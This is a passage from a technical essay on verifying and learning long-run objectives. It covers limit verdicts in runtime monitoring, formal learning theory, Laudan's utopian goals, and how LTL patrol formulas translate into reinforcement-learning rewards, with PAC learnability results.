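The verdicts discussed so far have had to be final. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a version of LTL in which a monitor may give a provisional verdict when no final one is available, judging the record as if the run had ended with it. Amjad and colleagues criticise how this handles infinite repetition. In their example, a light flashes on and off, and the claim is that it is on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "true" if the light was on at the last observation and "false" if it was off, so it depends on when one stops looking.

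Each verdict is arbitrary on its own, but the sequence of verdicts is more informative. If the light goes out for good, the verdict changes to "false" and stays there. If the light keeps flashing, the verdict keeps returning to "true". The method can therefore settle permanently on the right verdict about a light that has gone out for good, although no one could ever be sure that it had settled.

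In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently proposed judging methods of inquiry by this weaker standard. A method makes a guess after each observation, may revise it any number of times, and succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point onward. It need not signal when it has reached that point, and often it can't. William James had described the philosophical position in 1896, when he wrote that empiricists think we may attain the truth but cannot infallibly know when we have. Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour later built the idea into a general theory, usually called formal learning theory, about which scientific questions inquiry can answer.

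A method **verifies a claim in the limit** if it settles permanently on "yes" when the claim is true and never does so when the claim is false. For example, a method can verify in the limit that a robot visits a door only finitely often. It answers "no" at every step when the robot visits the door and "yes" at every other step. If the visits stop, it answers "yes" from then on, and if they never stop, it keeps returning to "no".

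A method **refutes a claim in the limit** if it settles permanently on "no" when the claim is false and never does so when the claim is true. The claim that the patrol objective is met can be refuted this way by swapping the two answers in the previous method, which gives the provisional verdicts on the flashing light.

A method **decides a claim in the limit** if it eventually settles on the correct answer, whether the claim is true or false. For example, a method can decide "the robot visits the door exactly once" by answering "no" until the first visit, "yes" after it, and "no" for good after a second. It changes its answer at most twice on any path. But if the robot does visit exactly once, no finite record can confirm it, because a second visit always remains possible.

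No method decides the patrol objective in the limit. Suppose one did, and imagine an adversary who controls the robot. The adversary sends the robot to the door every hour until the method outputs "yes". This must happen eventually, because otherwise the visits would continue forever and the method would never settle on the right answer. The adversary then keeps the robot away until the method outputs "no", which must also happen, because "no" is the right answer if the robot never returns. The adversary repeats these two steps forever. The resulting path contains infinitely many visits, so the right answer is "yes", but the method never stops changing its output.

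The adversary needs only that both outcomes remain possible after every record. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it is good or bad, and the adversary can start from any ugly prefix. So no method can decide a claim in the limit if the claim has an ugly prefix, which means that every claim decidable in the limit is BLS monitorable. But some monitorable claims are not decidable in the limit. "The robot presses the button, or visits the door infinitely often" is monitorable because a press at any time would settle it, but an adversary who never lets the robot press can defeat any method.

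*On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) treats possible observations as the basic open sets of a topological space and proves that a claim is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is "ω-constructible". This means that the claim splits into a countable list of cases, each of which combines something a finite record could confirm with something a finite record could refute. "Only finitely many visits" splits into "no visits after step 1", "no visits after step 2" and so on. Each of these is a safety property, and the method in effect provisionally accepts the earliest case that the record hasn't yet refuted. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses a related idea for decision in the limit, building claims by subtracting open sets from one another in layers. For example, "exactly one visit" is "at least one visit" minus "at least two visits".

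Gold's best-known application, from 1967, was to language learning. A learner hears sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses after each which language it is. For a simpler example, suppose a learner watches a robot that has a fixed list of doors in an endless corridor. Over time the robot visits every door on the list and no others, and the learner tries to guess the list. If the list is certain to be finite, guessing "the doors visited so far" is eventually right and stays right. But suppose the list might instead contain every door in the corridor. An adversary can then send the robot to door 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, add door 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If this continues forever, the robot visits every door, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

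Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that such problems are solvable only if each candidate has a finite sample that fits no smaller candidate contained within it. "Every door" has no such sample, since any finite set of doors also fits a finite list. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) restates Angluin's theorem as a separation condition on a topological space, known as $T_D$. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* arrived at the same condition for learning in general. The learner therefore fails because of the range of possibilities it has to allow for. If it could rule out "every door" in advance, it would succeed with the same observations.

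### What assumptions buy

The long-run frequency of an event is the value that its share of the trials approaches as the number of trials grows without end. Any finite record is compatible with any long-run frequency. If a robot delivers a million parcels without a mistake and then fails at every later delivery, its long-run success rate is 0, because the share of successful deliveries approaches 0 as the failures accumulate.

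Hans Reichenbach proposed using the observed frequency as the estimate of the long-run frequency and continuing to update it. If a long-run frequency exists, the estimate eventually comes within any given margin of it and stays there. This follows from the definition of a limit and needs no probability theory. But it doesn't establish how many trials are needed for a good enough estimate, which an engineer would want to know.

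Two further assumptions supply such a number. Suppose that each delivery succeeds with the same unknown chance $p$, and that the deliveries are independent, meaning that the outcome of some tells one nothing about the others once $p$ is given. Hoeffding's inequality then states that after $n$ deliveries the observed success rate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

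For a margin of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and an error probability of at most 5%, one needs $2e^{-0.0002n} \le 0.05$, so $n \ge \ln(40)/0.0002 \approx 18{,}444.4$. After 18,445 deliveries, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true chance $p$ with at least 95% confidence, whatever the value of $p$. Under the same assumptions, the long-run frequency equals $p$ with probability 1, so the estimate is also within 0.01 of the long-run frequency with at least 95% confidence.

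Assuming that the trials are independent makes the sample informative. If a faulty sensor repeats its first reading, every entry in the log has the same chance of being a success, but 18,445 entries contain no more information than one. Assuming that the chance of success is fixed allows the sample to support conclusions about future trials. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for independent trials whose chances differ, but then it bounds the distance to the average chance during the observed trials, and the robot may behave quite differently starting the next morning. The conclusion about the limit therefore depends on the chance staying the same in trials nobody has seen. Past records can be evidence against this assumption if the success rate has drifted, but they can't establish it.

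Applied to the patrol, the same assumptions are very strong. Suppose the robot has the same chance of visiting the door each day, independently of other days. A single logged visit shows that this chance is above zero, so the robot will visit infinitely many times with probability 1. Without the assumptions, ten years of punctual visits couldn't establish this. The conclusion rests almost entirely on the assumption, which rules out the one thing the owner was worried about, that the robot might get stuck for good.

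A weaker assumption allows for permanent breakdowns. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states, so the probabilities of the next state are fixed and depend only on the current state. It shows that a monitor can then always output "true" or "false" for any LTL claim, with a level of confidence. The assumption helps because, with probability 1, such a system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each state in that group infinitely often. Whether the robot will keep returning to the door forever then becomes a question of whether it has already entered its final group of states and whether the door is in that group.

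The answer still depends on how rare an undiscovered exit might be. Suppose the owner knows that the robot's nightly chance of permanent breakdown is either zero or at least one in a thousand. A robot with the fault would have just under a 5% chance of surviving 2,995 nights, so about eight years without a breakdown would justify concluding, at the 95% level, that the robot will never break down permanently. Without the known minimum, those eight years would fit a nightly chance of one in a hundred million about as well as a chance of zero, and even that small chance makes an eventual breakdown certain.

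The monitor in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) is less demanding still, because it gives no final verdict. It outputs a number that estimates whether an "infinitely often" requirement holds. Under mild assumptions about how frequently the relevant states appear, the number converges to 1 if the requirement holds and to 0 if it doesn't. No method can achieve this for unrestricted paths. If one could, answering "yes" whenever its number exceeded a half would decide the patrol in the limit, which is impossible. The monitor avoids this problem because the frequency assumptions stop the adversary from choosing the visits freely.

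Knowing a system's design can let observation confirm a claim that it could normally only refute. Bollig therefore defines monitorability for a claim and a model of the system together. In one of his examples, a system runs normally for some unknown time, emits either a single error signal or a single all-clear signal, and then runs normally forever. "No error ever occurs" is a safety property, which a log usually cannot confirm. In this example, the all-clear confirms it if the model is accurate, because the model contains no run in which an error follows the all-clear.

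### Is it irrational to pursue a goal one could not recognise?

In his 1984 book *Science and Values*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan objected to goals he called utopian and distinguished three kinds. A goal is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature show that nobody can reach it. His example was infallible knowledge, and a payoff of exactly 1 from the button that is always worth more later would be another. A goal is semantically utopian if its supporters can't say clearly what it is, as often happens with simplicity or elegance in science, or with keeping a room pleasant. A goal is epistemically utopian if it is clear but nobody has a criterion for telling whether it has been reached. Laudan had true theories in mind, but the patrol objective also fits this description.

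The argument against epistemically utopian goals is the most relevant one here, and it can be laid out as follows:

1. To pursue a goal rationally, one needs grounds for thinking that some actions serve it better than others.
2. One can have such grounds only if one could recognise the goal when one reached it.
3. Nobody could recognise reaching an epistemically utopian goal.
4. So nobody can pursue such a goal rationally.

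The first premise is hard to dispute. If none of an agent's actions could be expected to affect how well the goal is achieved, the goal would give the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

The third premise can hold at one time and fail at another, because whether people can recognise a goal depends on what they know. Before mathematicians proved which sphere packing is densest in eight dimensions, someone who had that packing could not have recognised it as the best. The proof made this possible, though the packing and the goal stayed the same. If Laudan's principle ruled out the search before the proof, it would have ruled out some of the work that made the answer recognisable.

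The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which seems to be false. A person who writes a will can't observe whether the heirs respect it, but can know that a clear and properly witnessed document makes this more likely. Laudan could answer that other people will be able to observe it. Formal learning theory provides a harder case for him. The method for "exactly one visit" provably settles on the right answer after at most two changes of mind. The proof gives anyone who wants a true answer excellent grounds for using the method, even if no one ever recognises that the current answer is the final one.

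Armando Cíntora has defended ideals against Laudan's attack. The natural defence is that an ideal can guide action without being reached, because one can try to come closer to it. This reply works even for some demonstrably utopian goals. Nobody can earn exactly 1 from the button, but the longer of any two waits earns an amount closer to 1. The reply doesn't help with semantically utopian goals, because closeness to an undefined goal is also undefined. Laudan's objection to such a goal stands until someone makes the goal more precise.

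Laudan had a reply to talk of closeness. In "A Confutation of Convergent Realism", from 1981, he complained that philosophers who describe science as approaching the truth had neither explained what approximate truth is nor shown how anyone could detect it. Ilkka Niiniluoto spent much of his career trying to meet this demand. He starts from a list of rival hypotheses $h_1, h_2, \dots$, exactly one of which is true, and a measure $\mathrm{Tr}(g, h_i)$ of how close a conjecture $g$ would be to the truth if $h_i$ were true. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is true, he weights each case by its probability on the evidence $e$:

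$$\mathrm{ver}(g \mid e) = \sum_i P(h_i \mid e)\,\mathrm{Tr}(g, h_i).$$

The kissing number in five dimensions is known to lie between 40 and 44. Let the closeness of a guess be 1 minus a quarter of its distance from the true number. If all five values are equally probable, the guess 42 has an expected closeness of 0.7 and the guess 40 has 0.5, although both are equally likely to be exactly right. If the evidence instead gives 40 a probability of 80% and each of the others 5%, the guess 40 scores 0.875 and 42 scores 0.55. One can therefore compare guesses without knowing the answer, and revise the comparison as evidence comes in.

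This partly meets Laudan's demand. It explains what an estimate of closeness is and how evidence bears on it, but the estimate depends on the probabilities and the chosen distance measure, and it requires the true hypothesis to be on the list. As the example shows, changing the probabilities alone can reverse the ranking. Someone who doubts that science has good probabilities for its deepest theories will doubt its estimates of closeness just as much. But this is an ordinary difficulty of reasoning under uncertainty, and it does not come close to showing that the goal is irrational.

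An agent may be able to recognise that it has reached a goal without being able to recognise progress toward it, or the reverse. Someone trying combinations on a safe knows when it opens but cannot tell how close a wrong combination was. A program searching for dense packings can tell that one packing is denser than another, but not that a packing is the densest possible. Laudan's argument requires that reaching the goal be recognisable, but the first premise, the plausible one, supports at most requiring some reason to expect improvement.

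Even so, defenders of ideals should be careful about what they count as coming closer. When an objective jumps at the limit, an agent can get closer to the endpoint without getting closer to the endpoint's value. An agent that steers by the endpoint can then end up with a bad outcome, as Eve does when she eats the whole apple.

A patrol robot that has returned to the door for ten years is no closer to completing an endless series of visits than one that started this morning, so progress can't mean visits completed. It has to mean a better policy, one more likely to keep the robot returning forever. If an engineer cuts the nightly chance of permanent breakdown from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected time to breakdown rises from about three years to more than 2,700. Yet the value of the patrol objective stays at zero, as it does for any fixed chance of breakdown above zero.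 To raise the value, the engineer would have to make the nightly chances shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the chance were one in a thousand on the first night and halved every night after that, the robot would keep going forever with a probability of about 99.8%. This is hardly realistic for a robot whose parts wear out, so an owner who wants improvements to raise the robot's score has to base that score on something else, such as expected time to breakdown.

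## Writing long-run objectives as rewards

A reinforcement learning program learns from a reward at each step, but the patrol objective gives a single score to an endless path. Training a patrol robot therefore requires choosing what reward to give at each step and how to combine the rewards. Both choices can change which policy is best.

### Three ways to score an endless run

Let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$. The **discounted return** of a policy $\pi$ weights each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

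$$V_\gamma^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big].$$

This criterion gives almost no weight to the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that reward is only 100 seconds away.

The **long-run average** treats all steps alike:

$$V_{\text{avg}}^\pi = \liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

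The formula uses "lim inf" because an average may never settle. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it rests. If it works for 1 step, rests for 10, works for 100, rests for 1,000 and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91, and the formula takes the lower figure. No finite beginning affects the long-run average, so a robot that idles for a million years and then works perfectly scores as well as one that starts at once.

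The third criterion uses no rewards. For an LTL formula $\varphi$, the value of a policy is the **probability of satisfaction**, $V_\varphi^\pi = \Pr(w \models \varphi)$, where $w$ is the endless path and $\models$ means "satisfies". Only whether the formula holds matters. If $\varphi$ requires infinitely many visits to the door, a robot that visits every century scores the same as one that visits every hour. A robot that patrols for a thousand years and then stops scores 0, as does one that never leaves its charger.

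### A delay that reverses the choice

Suppose option A pays nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that, while option B pays 0.5 per step from the beginning. A has the higher long-run average, 1 against 0.5. Under discounting the two are worth

$$V_\gamma^A = \frac{\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_\gamma^B = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma},$$

so A wins only if $\gamma^{100} > 0.5$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.9931. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, B wins by 50 to 36.6. At $\gamma = 0.995$, A wins by about 121 to 100.

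Whatever discount factor the engineer picks, a long enough delay makes the agent prefer B, the option that is worse in the long run. Raising the factor only increases the delay required, from 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ to 693 at 0.999 and 6,932 at 0.9999. As with the button, this preference is correct if the discounting reflects a real risk of breakdown, but it is a mistake if the engineer picked the factor because training works well with it.

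### Blackwell optimality

A policy is **Blackwell optimal** if it maximises the discounted return for every discount factor close enough to 1. That is, there is some $\bar\gamma < 1$ such that the policy is optimal for every $\gamma$ with $\bar\gamma \le \gamma < 1$. The criterion is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who studied it in 1962. In the delay example, A is Blackwell optimal, and $\bar\gamma$ can be any number slightly above 0.9931.

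*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) restates an earlier result that an environment with finitely many states and actions always has a Blackwell-optimal policy that needs no memory and also maximises the long-run average. However, a policy that maximises the average may not be Blackwell optimal. If a third option gives a reward of 1 per step after a delay of a million steps, its average equals A's, but A has a higher discounted return at every discount factor. Blackwell optimality therefore takes account of long-run reward, as the average does, but also of reward lost at the start.

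The robot whose button is always worth more if pressed later has no Blackwell-optimal plan. The optimal waiting time keeps growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no single plan is best for all discount factors near 1. This doesn't contradict the existence result, which requires a finite set of states, because the button's reward depends on a step count that grows without limit.

Blackwell optimality does not give the engineer a discount factor to use, because the threshold $\bar\gamma$ depends on the environment. A delay of 10,000 steps would raise it from 0.9931 to about 0.99993, so the engineer can't determine the threshold without knowing the delay.

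### Turning a formula into rewards

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) formalised the question of whether an engineer can translate a formula such as "infinitely often at the door" into rewards whose best policies are also best for the formula. The engineer knows the environment's states and actions but not its transition probabilities, so the same translation has to work whatever those probabilities are. The rewards may come from a reward machine, which has a finite memory, updates its internal state at each step and gives a reward that depends on both that state and the step.

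Discounted rewards fail even for "eventually reach the depot". Suppose a robot stands at a junction. The corridor on the left takes it to the depot at once with probability 0.999 and otherwise drops it into a pit for good. The stiff gate on the right also leads to the depot, but has only a one in a million chance of opening at each step. Going right is the better policy because the gate will eventually open with probability 1. But if the robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.999, going left is worth about 0.998 and going right about 0.001. Going right would be worth more only if the discount factor exceeded roughly 0.999999999, and a stiffer gate would require a factor even closer to 1.

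Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem. If the gate never opened, going left would be the only way to the depot, so any correct reward must favour going left by some margin in that case. Discounting limits the total reward available after any given step, and beyond some step that total is too small to outweigh the margin. If the gate is very likely to stay shut until then, the reward still favours going left, although going right is now better. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

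Long-run averages make "eventually" easy to express. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached the depot, so the average equals the probability of ever reaching it. For "never collides", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first collision.

"Infinitely often" is harder to write as a reward. The natural choice, a reward of 1 for each visit to the door, can favour the wrong route. Suppose one route has a 0.99 probability of letting the robot visit at every step forever and otherwise strands it, while another guarantees a visit every thousandth step forever. The first route has the higher expected average reward, 0.99 against 0.001, but it satisfies the formula with probability 0.99, while the second satisfies it with probability 1. Alur and colleagues show that every reward machine has this problem if its only input is whether the robot is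 at the door. Such a machine must give more reward for endless visiting than for endless absence. Because its memory is finite, a pattern of long absences and rare visits can receive almost as little reward as some pattern of endless absence, and the machine will then favour a slightly risky route with constant visits over a safe route with rare ones.

Earlier work left open whether a machine could do better if it was built for a particular set of states and actions and could read them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed in 2024 that it could, for LTL and for the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, which are those that finite automata reading infinite paths can express.

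The machine needs memory, which the 2024 paper illustrates with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that has made its one visit and parked gets the same long-run average reward as a car that parked at the start, so no such reward can distinguish them. A machine that tracks whether the car has visited never, once or more than once can give a reward of 1 while the count is one.

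For a general formula, the machine works as follows:

1. It runs an automaton that tracks the formula, and it records every transition it has seen so far.
2. From this record it picks out loops that would satisfy the formula. A loop here is a set of situations with one prescribed action for each, such that an agent taking those actions would, as far as the record shows, stay in the set forever and visit all of it again and again.
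3. It pays 1 per step while the agent is in such a loop. If the agent departs from the prescribed action, the payments stop.
4. When it sees a new transition, it works out the loops afresh and gives the agent another chance.

Prescribing a single action matters because a region from which the robot could keep visiting the door may also contain a corner where it could stay forever. Without the prescription, the robot would earn the full reward for staying in that corner.

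The record may be incomplete, so the machine may at first reward a loop that the agent can fall out of. But an agent that stays on the loop takes the same actions infinitely often, and with probability 1 it eventually sees every transition they can cause. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that a policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and that for every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as that probability. A policy that maximises average reward therefore also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, and a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best probability.

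The translation greatly increases the number of situations a standard learning method must distinguish. With ten environment states, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 800 conceivable transitions. Storing which of them have occurred takes only 800 bits, but the method treats each of the $2^{800}$ possible records as a separate situation. If the engineer knows in advance which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

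Alur and colleagues had also asked about a looser kind of translation, which may alter the environment as long as the altered version can still be simulated without knowing the probabilities. The 2024 result appears to settle this question for average rewards too, because a translation that leaves the environment unchanged is a special case. For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues proved that even a looser translation of "always safe" cannot guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula, if each step of the altered environment uses a bounded number of real steps. They left the unbounded case open.

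### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

A correct reward still has to be learned from, and here the usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The engineer chooses a margin $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The agent takes $N$ steps in the environment, with the right to restart, and then outputs a policy $\hat\pi$, which must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(V^{\hat\pi} \ge V^* - \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

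An objective is PAC-learnable if a bound on $N$ can be computed in advance from $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows them before training.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any path settle whether the path satisfies it. "At the door at the next step" is finitary, but "never collides", "eventually presses the button" and the patrol formula are not. Finitary formulas, which an agent can learn in bounded time, are also exactly the LTL formulas for which a monitor can catch every violation and every satisfaction.

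The proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. In each, the agent starts in a waiting state and has two actions, and the objective is to reach the goal eventually. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal with probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that knew its environment could reach the goal with probability 1 by repeating the right action.

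The agent can tell the two environments apart only if it leaves the waiting state, and the probability that it does so at least once in $N$ steps is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, this bound is about 1% for 10,000 steps. Otherwise, the agent only sees itself stay in the waiting state, which would have happened in either environment.

It then has to output a policy without knowing which environment it is in. Both actions leave the waiting state equally often, and an action that leads to the goal in one environment leads to the trap in the other, so any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1. If the margin is below one half, no policy is good enough in both. In at least one environment, the agent therefore produces a good enough policy with a probability of at most about 50.5%, which is half of the uninformative 99% plus all of the informative 1%.

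Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of steps,

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

For a failure probability of 5%, the bound is about 2.3 million steps when $p$ is one in a million and 2.3 billion when $p$ is one in a billion. As $p$ approaches 0 the bound grows without limit, so no number of steps is enough for all environments. This is true even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

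The result extends to every non-finitary formula because each has an endless path that satisfies or violates it, but whose verdict could still be reversed after any number of steps. For the patrol formula, one such path visits the door at every step, since the robot could still stop visiting for good at any point. The proof relabels the two environments so that the robot visits the door while it waits, keeps visiting forever if it reaches the "goal", and never visits again if it falls into the "trap". Learning to satisfy the patrol formula is then the same problem as learning to reach the goal.

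The team also ran existing algorithms for LTL objectives on these environments, with five values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. For the algorithm whose results they show in most detail, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from near 0 to near 1 with more training, at every value of $p$. But the training needed to reach a 90% chance grew steeply as $p$ shrank, so an engineer who doesn't know $p$ can't tell how much of the necessary training the agent has done.

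Alur and colleagues reached a similar result for "always safe" at about the same time. Their explanation, perhaps the more intuitive one, is that a small error about the environment can completely change the value of an endless objective. As with the patrol robot's breakdowns, raising the chance of a fatal fault from zero to one in a billion per step lowers the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0. Such an error barely changes a discounted return. With a reward of 1 per safe step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the fault lowers the return of 100 by about 0.00001. Long-run averages can express "always safe", so they are as sensitive to these errors as LTL formulas are, and the 2024 translation therefore doesn't make the patrol objective PAC-learnable.

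### Why continuity is enough

The 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues gives the corresponding positive result for objectives in general, including those with scores other than yes or no. An objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a path determines the path's score to any desired accuracy.

The idea of the proof is to cut off the future. For a tolerance $\eta$, continuity provides a horizon $H$ such that paths with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\eta$ of each other. The learner replaces everything after step $H$ with a fixed filler, say one state and action repeated forever, and scores the resulting path instead. This changes no path's score by more than $\eta$. The new objective depends only on the first $H$ steps, so one can treat each possible history as a state and pay the whole score at step $H$. Algorithms with PAC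 guarantees for such finite problems already existed. If one of them finds a policy within $\eta$ of the best for the shortened objective, that policy is within $3\eta$ of the best for the original, because the shortening can overrate the chosen policy by $\eta$ and underrate the best one by $\eta$. Setting $\eta = \epsilon/3$ finishes the argument. (The paper counts $2\eta$ and uses halves, a slip that doesn't affect the theorem.)

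The theorem's bound is finite but may be extremely large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 steps to determine the discounted total to within 1. With ten states and two actions, there are about $10^{597}$ histories of that length. Learning methods made for discounted rewards avoid this problem because they don't need to distinguish between histories, but there may be no such shortcut for a general continuous objective.

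If a program can compute the objective to any accuracy by reading enough of the path, then the objective is continuous and another program can compute the horizon, so the learner can be implemented. Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, and Yang and colleagues construct an artificial objective that is learnable without it. They conjecture that most, if not all, of the learnable objectives already in the literature meet their condition.

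### Knowing how slow the environment is

The negative theorem applies when one bound must hold for all environments, so an engineer who can rule some of them out may escape it. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, identify a single number that is enough for this, the recurrence time. For a robot with a fixed policy, the $\epsilon$-recurrence time is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, a run of $T$ steps includes two visits to every state in its final group, the one it never leaves. For an environment, it is the largest such value over all policies that choose actions from the current state alone. After $T$ steps, the states the robot keeps revisiting are very probably the ones it will revisit forever.

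Given $T$, their algorithm explores by optimism. It builds a model of the environment and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In the model, a state-action pair leads straight to success until it has been tried a set number of times. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy in the model, runs it for $T$ steps and updates the counts. The optimism leads the agent to keep trying actions with low counts, and it stops once every pair it could meet within $T$ steps has been tried often enough. The result is within $6\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps grows at most as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\epsilon^4$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

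They tested it on a small grid in which a robot had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. Together with the automaton for the formula, the problem had 12 states and 4 actions, and its recurrence time was 19 steps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, they calculated that each state-action pair needed about 71 million trials, and the program took about 40 minutes. The guarantee was only for a policy within 0.3 of the best, but every run they observed ended with an optimal policy. They suggest that the required number of trials may be larger than necessary.

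In Yang and colleagues' pair of environments, when $p$ is one in a million, the recurrence time for $\epsilon = 0.05$ is about three million steps. Telling the agent this number reveals how long it has to wait for an informative move, and the proof relied on the agent not knowing that.

Knowing other facts can also be enough. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound on the recurrence time from the smallest nonzero transition probability, $p_{\min}$:

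$$T \le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)} .$$

This helps more in theory than in practice. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it allows a recurrence time of about 740 billion steps. An earlier algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) instead requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible. In the pair of environments, this knowledge would immediately reveal which action can lead to the goal.

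Such knowledge might come from a manufacturer that knows roughly how often its motors fail, but the robot can't work out a minimum probability from its own uneventful log, just as it couldn't for the nightly breakdowns.

### Surrogate rewards with a limit nobody reaches

Most practical work instead trains the agent on a reward that matches the formula only as the reward's parameters approach a limit. Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early method for translating formulas into such rewards in 2014. Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples to that method and proposed their own.

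In Hahn and colleagues' scheme, each visit to the door ends the run in a "win" with a small probability $1-\lambda$, and the agent maximises its chance of winning. A robot that visits forever wins with probability 1, as it should. But with $\lambda = 0.999$, a robot that visits 5,000 times and then wears out wins with probability 99.3%, although its patrol score is 0. The scheme would rank it above a robot that fails immediately in 2% of cases and otherwise patrols forever.

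Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors. Each visit gives a reward of $1-\gamma_1$ and multiplies all later rewards by $\gamma_1$, while each step away from the door multiplies them by $\gamma_2$, which is closer to 1. If $\gamma_2$ were exactly 1, any robot that kept visiting forever would earn a total of 1, however rarely it visited. Suppose $\gamma_1 = 0.99$, $\gamma_2 = 0.9999$ and a step lasts an hour. A robot that visits once a day then earns about 0.81, and one that visits once a year earns 0.017. Both satisfy the patrol formula, so the scheme undervalues slow robots that never stop. Hahn and colleagues' scheme has a different problem, because it overvalues robots that stop late.

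In both schemes, once the parameters are close enough to 1, the best policy for the surrogate is also best for the formula. How close they must be depends on the environment and the formula. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so nobody can compute it before learning them. In practice, people set the parameters to large default values.

For any fixed values of its two discount factors, the surrogate is a computable objective, and Yang and colleagues prove that it is therefore PAC-learnable. They add that the same method of proof works for the other schemes of this kind. So an engineer can have a guarantee that the agent's policy is near-optimal for the surrogate, but not that the surrogate ranks policies as the formula does. The uncertainty now lies in the choice of discount factors rather than in the training, and it is easier to overlook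 there.

### Learning without a deadline

An engineer can also keep the formula and give up the advance bound on training time. One option is to accept whatever guarantee the agent can produce. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger runs for a given time on "eventually" objectives, then returns a policy and a margin within which it is optimal. Yang and colleagues note that the margin may be 1, which guarantees nothing because probabilities never differ by more than 1, though the engineer can at least see when this happens.

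The other option is to require only that the agent's policies eventually become optimal and stay optimal. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm achieves this for all LTL formulas without outside knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that one does. The algorithm first translates the formula into average rewards, then solves an endless series of discounted problems. In round $k$ it runs a PAC algorithm with discount factor $1-1/k$, margin $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$.

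The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. In the other rounds, a policy with a lower long-run average eventually can't be selected, because its shortfall in discounted return grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ while the permitted margin shrinks. Blackwell optimality guarantees that a single policy is best at all discount factors near 1, so the successive problems don't require the agent to keep changing policy forever.

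This is consistent with the earlier result that no method can decide in the limit whether a robot visits its door infinitely often. That result allowed an adversary to choose every visit after seeing the method's latest answer. Here the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, which no adversary can change.

In the delay example, the discount factor first exceeds 0.9931 in round 145. From then on, the agent selects option A in every successful round. If the delay were 10,000 steps, the switch would come in round 14,428. An engineer who checked at round 10,000 would find that the agent had chosen B almost every time, and nothing in its record would suggest that it was about to change.

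## Objectives defined by an ideal judgement that is never carried out

The patrol objective is hard to learn, but an engineer can write it down, whereas nobody can write down a formula for a good future. People disagree about what a good future includes, and most expect to change their minds about some of it, so a formula that captured their current opinions would include the mistakes in them.

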